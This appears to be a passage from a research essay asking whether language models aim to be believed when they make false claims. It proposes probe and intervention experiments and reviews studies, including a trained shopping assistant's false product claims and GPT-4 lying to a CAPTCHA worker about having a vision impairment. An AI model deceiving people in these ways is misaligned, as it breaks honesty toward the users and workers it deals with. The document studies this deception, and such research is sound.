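The clearest way to distinguish an aim of being believed from other explanations would be to change what the listener knows, and the main experiments didn't do this with a trained model. The shopping assistant's customers could never see the record, and the booking assistant's users could never see the error. A researcher could take the trained shopping assistant, keep the same product without the feature, and tell the assistant in half of the conversations that the customer has the record open on her screen. Fewer false claims about the feature in those conversations would be some evidence that the assistant adjusts its claims to what she will believe, while the same rate would show that it doesn't.

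The C-4 example shows why such a test needs controls. Mentioning the record might make the assistant consult it more carefully, even if the customer can't see it. To check for this, the researcher could mention in the other half of the conversations that the record is open on a colleague's screen. This should draw the same attention to the record but give the customer no way to catch a lie. Another version could give the customer a reason to hope the feature is missing, such as expensive replacement parts. This would help distinguish an agreeable assistant, which would tend to say "no", from one that says "yes" out of habit.

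Even a clear result would leave some doubt about whether the model aims to be believed. Training with both informed and uninformed customers could teach a model to stick to the record whenever a customer mentions having it, without representing what the customer believes. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell such a rule from an aim.

### Evidence about represented intentions

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, doubt that language models have communicative intentions. A lecturer's intention to explain an objection to utilitarianism is fairly definite, lasts for a while, fits with her other beliefs and plans, and serves a larger intention to teach. A language model gives mostly correct facts about birds when asked to respond as a bird scientist, but may claim that birds are robots when asked to respond as a conspiracy theorist.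 Millière and Buckner also argue that models can't plan over long periods, but this argument has dated now that models can work through long tasks. The inconsistency between roles is harder to dismiss, although actors also say different things in different roles and still have intentions of their own.

In a safety test described in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, then told him it had a vision impairment. This looks much more like an aim of being believed than anything in the shopping experiments. But the people running the test had given GPT-4 the task that made the lie useful, and Millière and Buckner describe the case as an anecdote that outsiders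 couldn't examine. It suggests that a model can adopt such an aim for the length of a task, but not that feedback training leaves it with one.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how a model could take on a writer's aim. People wrote most of the text used in pretraining, and they had beliefs and purposes. A model that can infer these from the beginning of a document will predict the rest better. Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia that had three types of author: some believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who had written which. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When he set that activity to the average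 for the first type, 89% of the statements the network produced matched that type's beliefs.

Larger models show a similar effect. In research that Andreas reviews, a model truthfully answered about 38% of a set of misleading questions with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

Andreas says that his network as a whole had no communicative intention, since it would state one author's beliefs in one article and contradict them in the next. But his account suggests how feedback training could matter. If evaluators reward answers like a confident salesman's, training might make the model write as that kind of author more consistently, and the model might also come to represent that author's desire to persuade. None of the studies Andreas reviews tested this. His examples also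 come from older models, and each covers only a small part of what an author might believe or want.

The July 2026 preprint *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides more recent evidence on whether models represent what kind of response a person wants. Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both messages in a pair ended in the same words, and only an earlier clause showed what the sender wanted. Kwon trained probes to identify the sender's wish from a model's internal activity just before it replied, and tested them on phrasings not used in training. In six models from four families, the best probes identified the wish every time, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. The probes were still 87–95% accurate when the message only implied the wish, for instance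 by mentioning that the object was a birthday present.

Three of the six models often failed to act on this information. Qwen2.5-3B gave unrequested feedback to about a third of the people who wanted only recognition. When Kwon strengthened a related pattern in the network's activity, nearly all of these replies left the feedback out. The same change also suppressed feedback that people had asked for, which fell from about four-fifths of replies to about a tenth in two of the models.

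Kwon's results concern the user's intentions, not the model's. They do weaken one reason for thinking that a model couldn't aim to be believed, which is that it has no information about the minds of the people it talks to. But a swindler has to anticipate what his victim will believe after hearing him, and a probe for what someone wants doesn't show that a model anticipates that. A model can also represent a user's wish without acting on it, so even if a probe found that a model represented what a listener was likely to believe, this alone wouldn't show that its answers were aimed at producing that belief.

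In the two pretrained models that Kwon tested, probes identified the sender's wish about 99% of the time, before any instruction tuning. Feedback training therefore can't have created this ability, though it could change how the model uses it. To test for such a change, a researcher could find activity in the model that predicts whether a listener will accept a claim, alter that activity, and see whether the model switches to a claim or an argument that the listener would find easier to believe. If the alteration had little effect before feedback training and a large effect afterwards, even when the claim was false, the third premise would no longer have to rest on the model's history.
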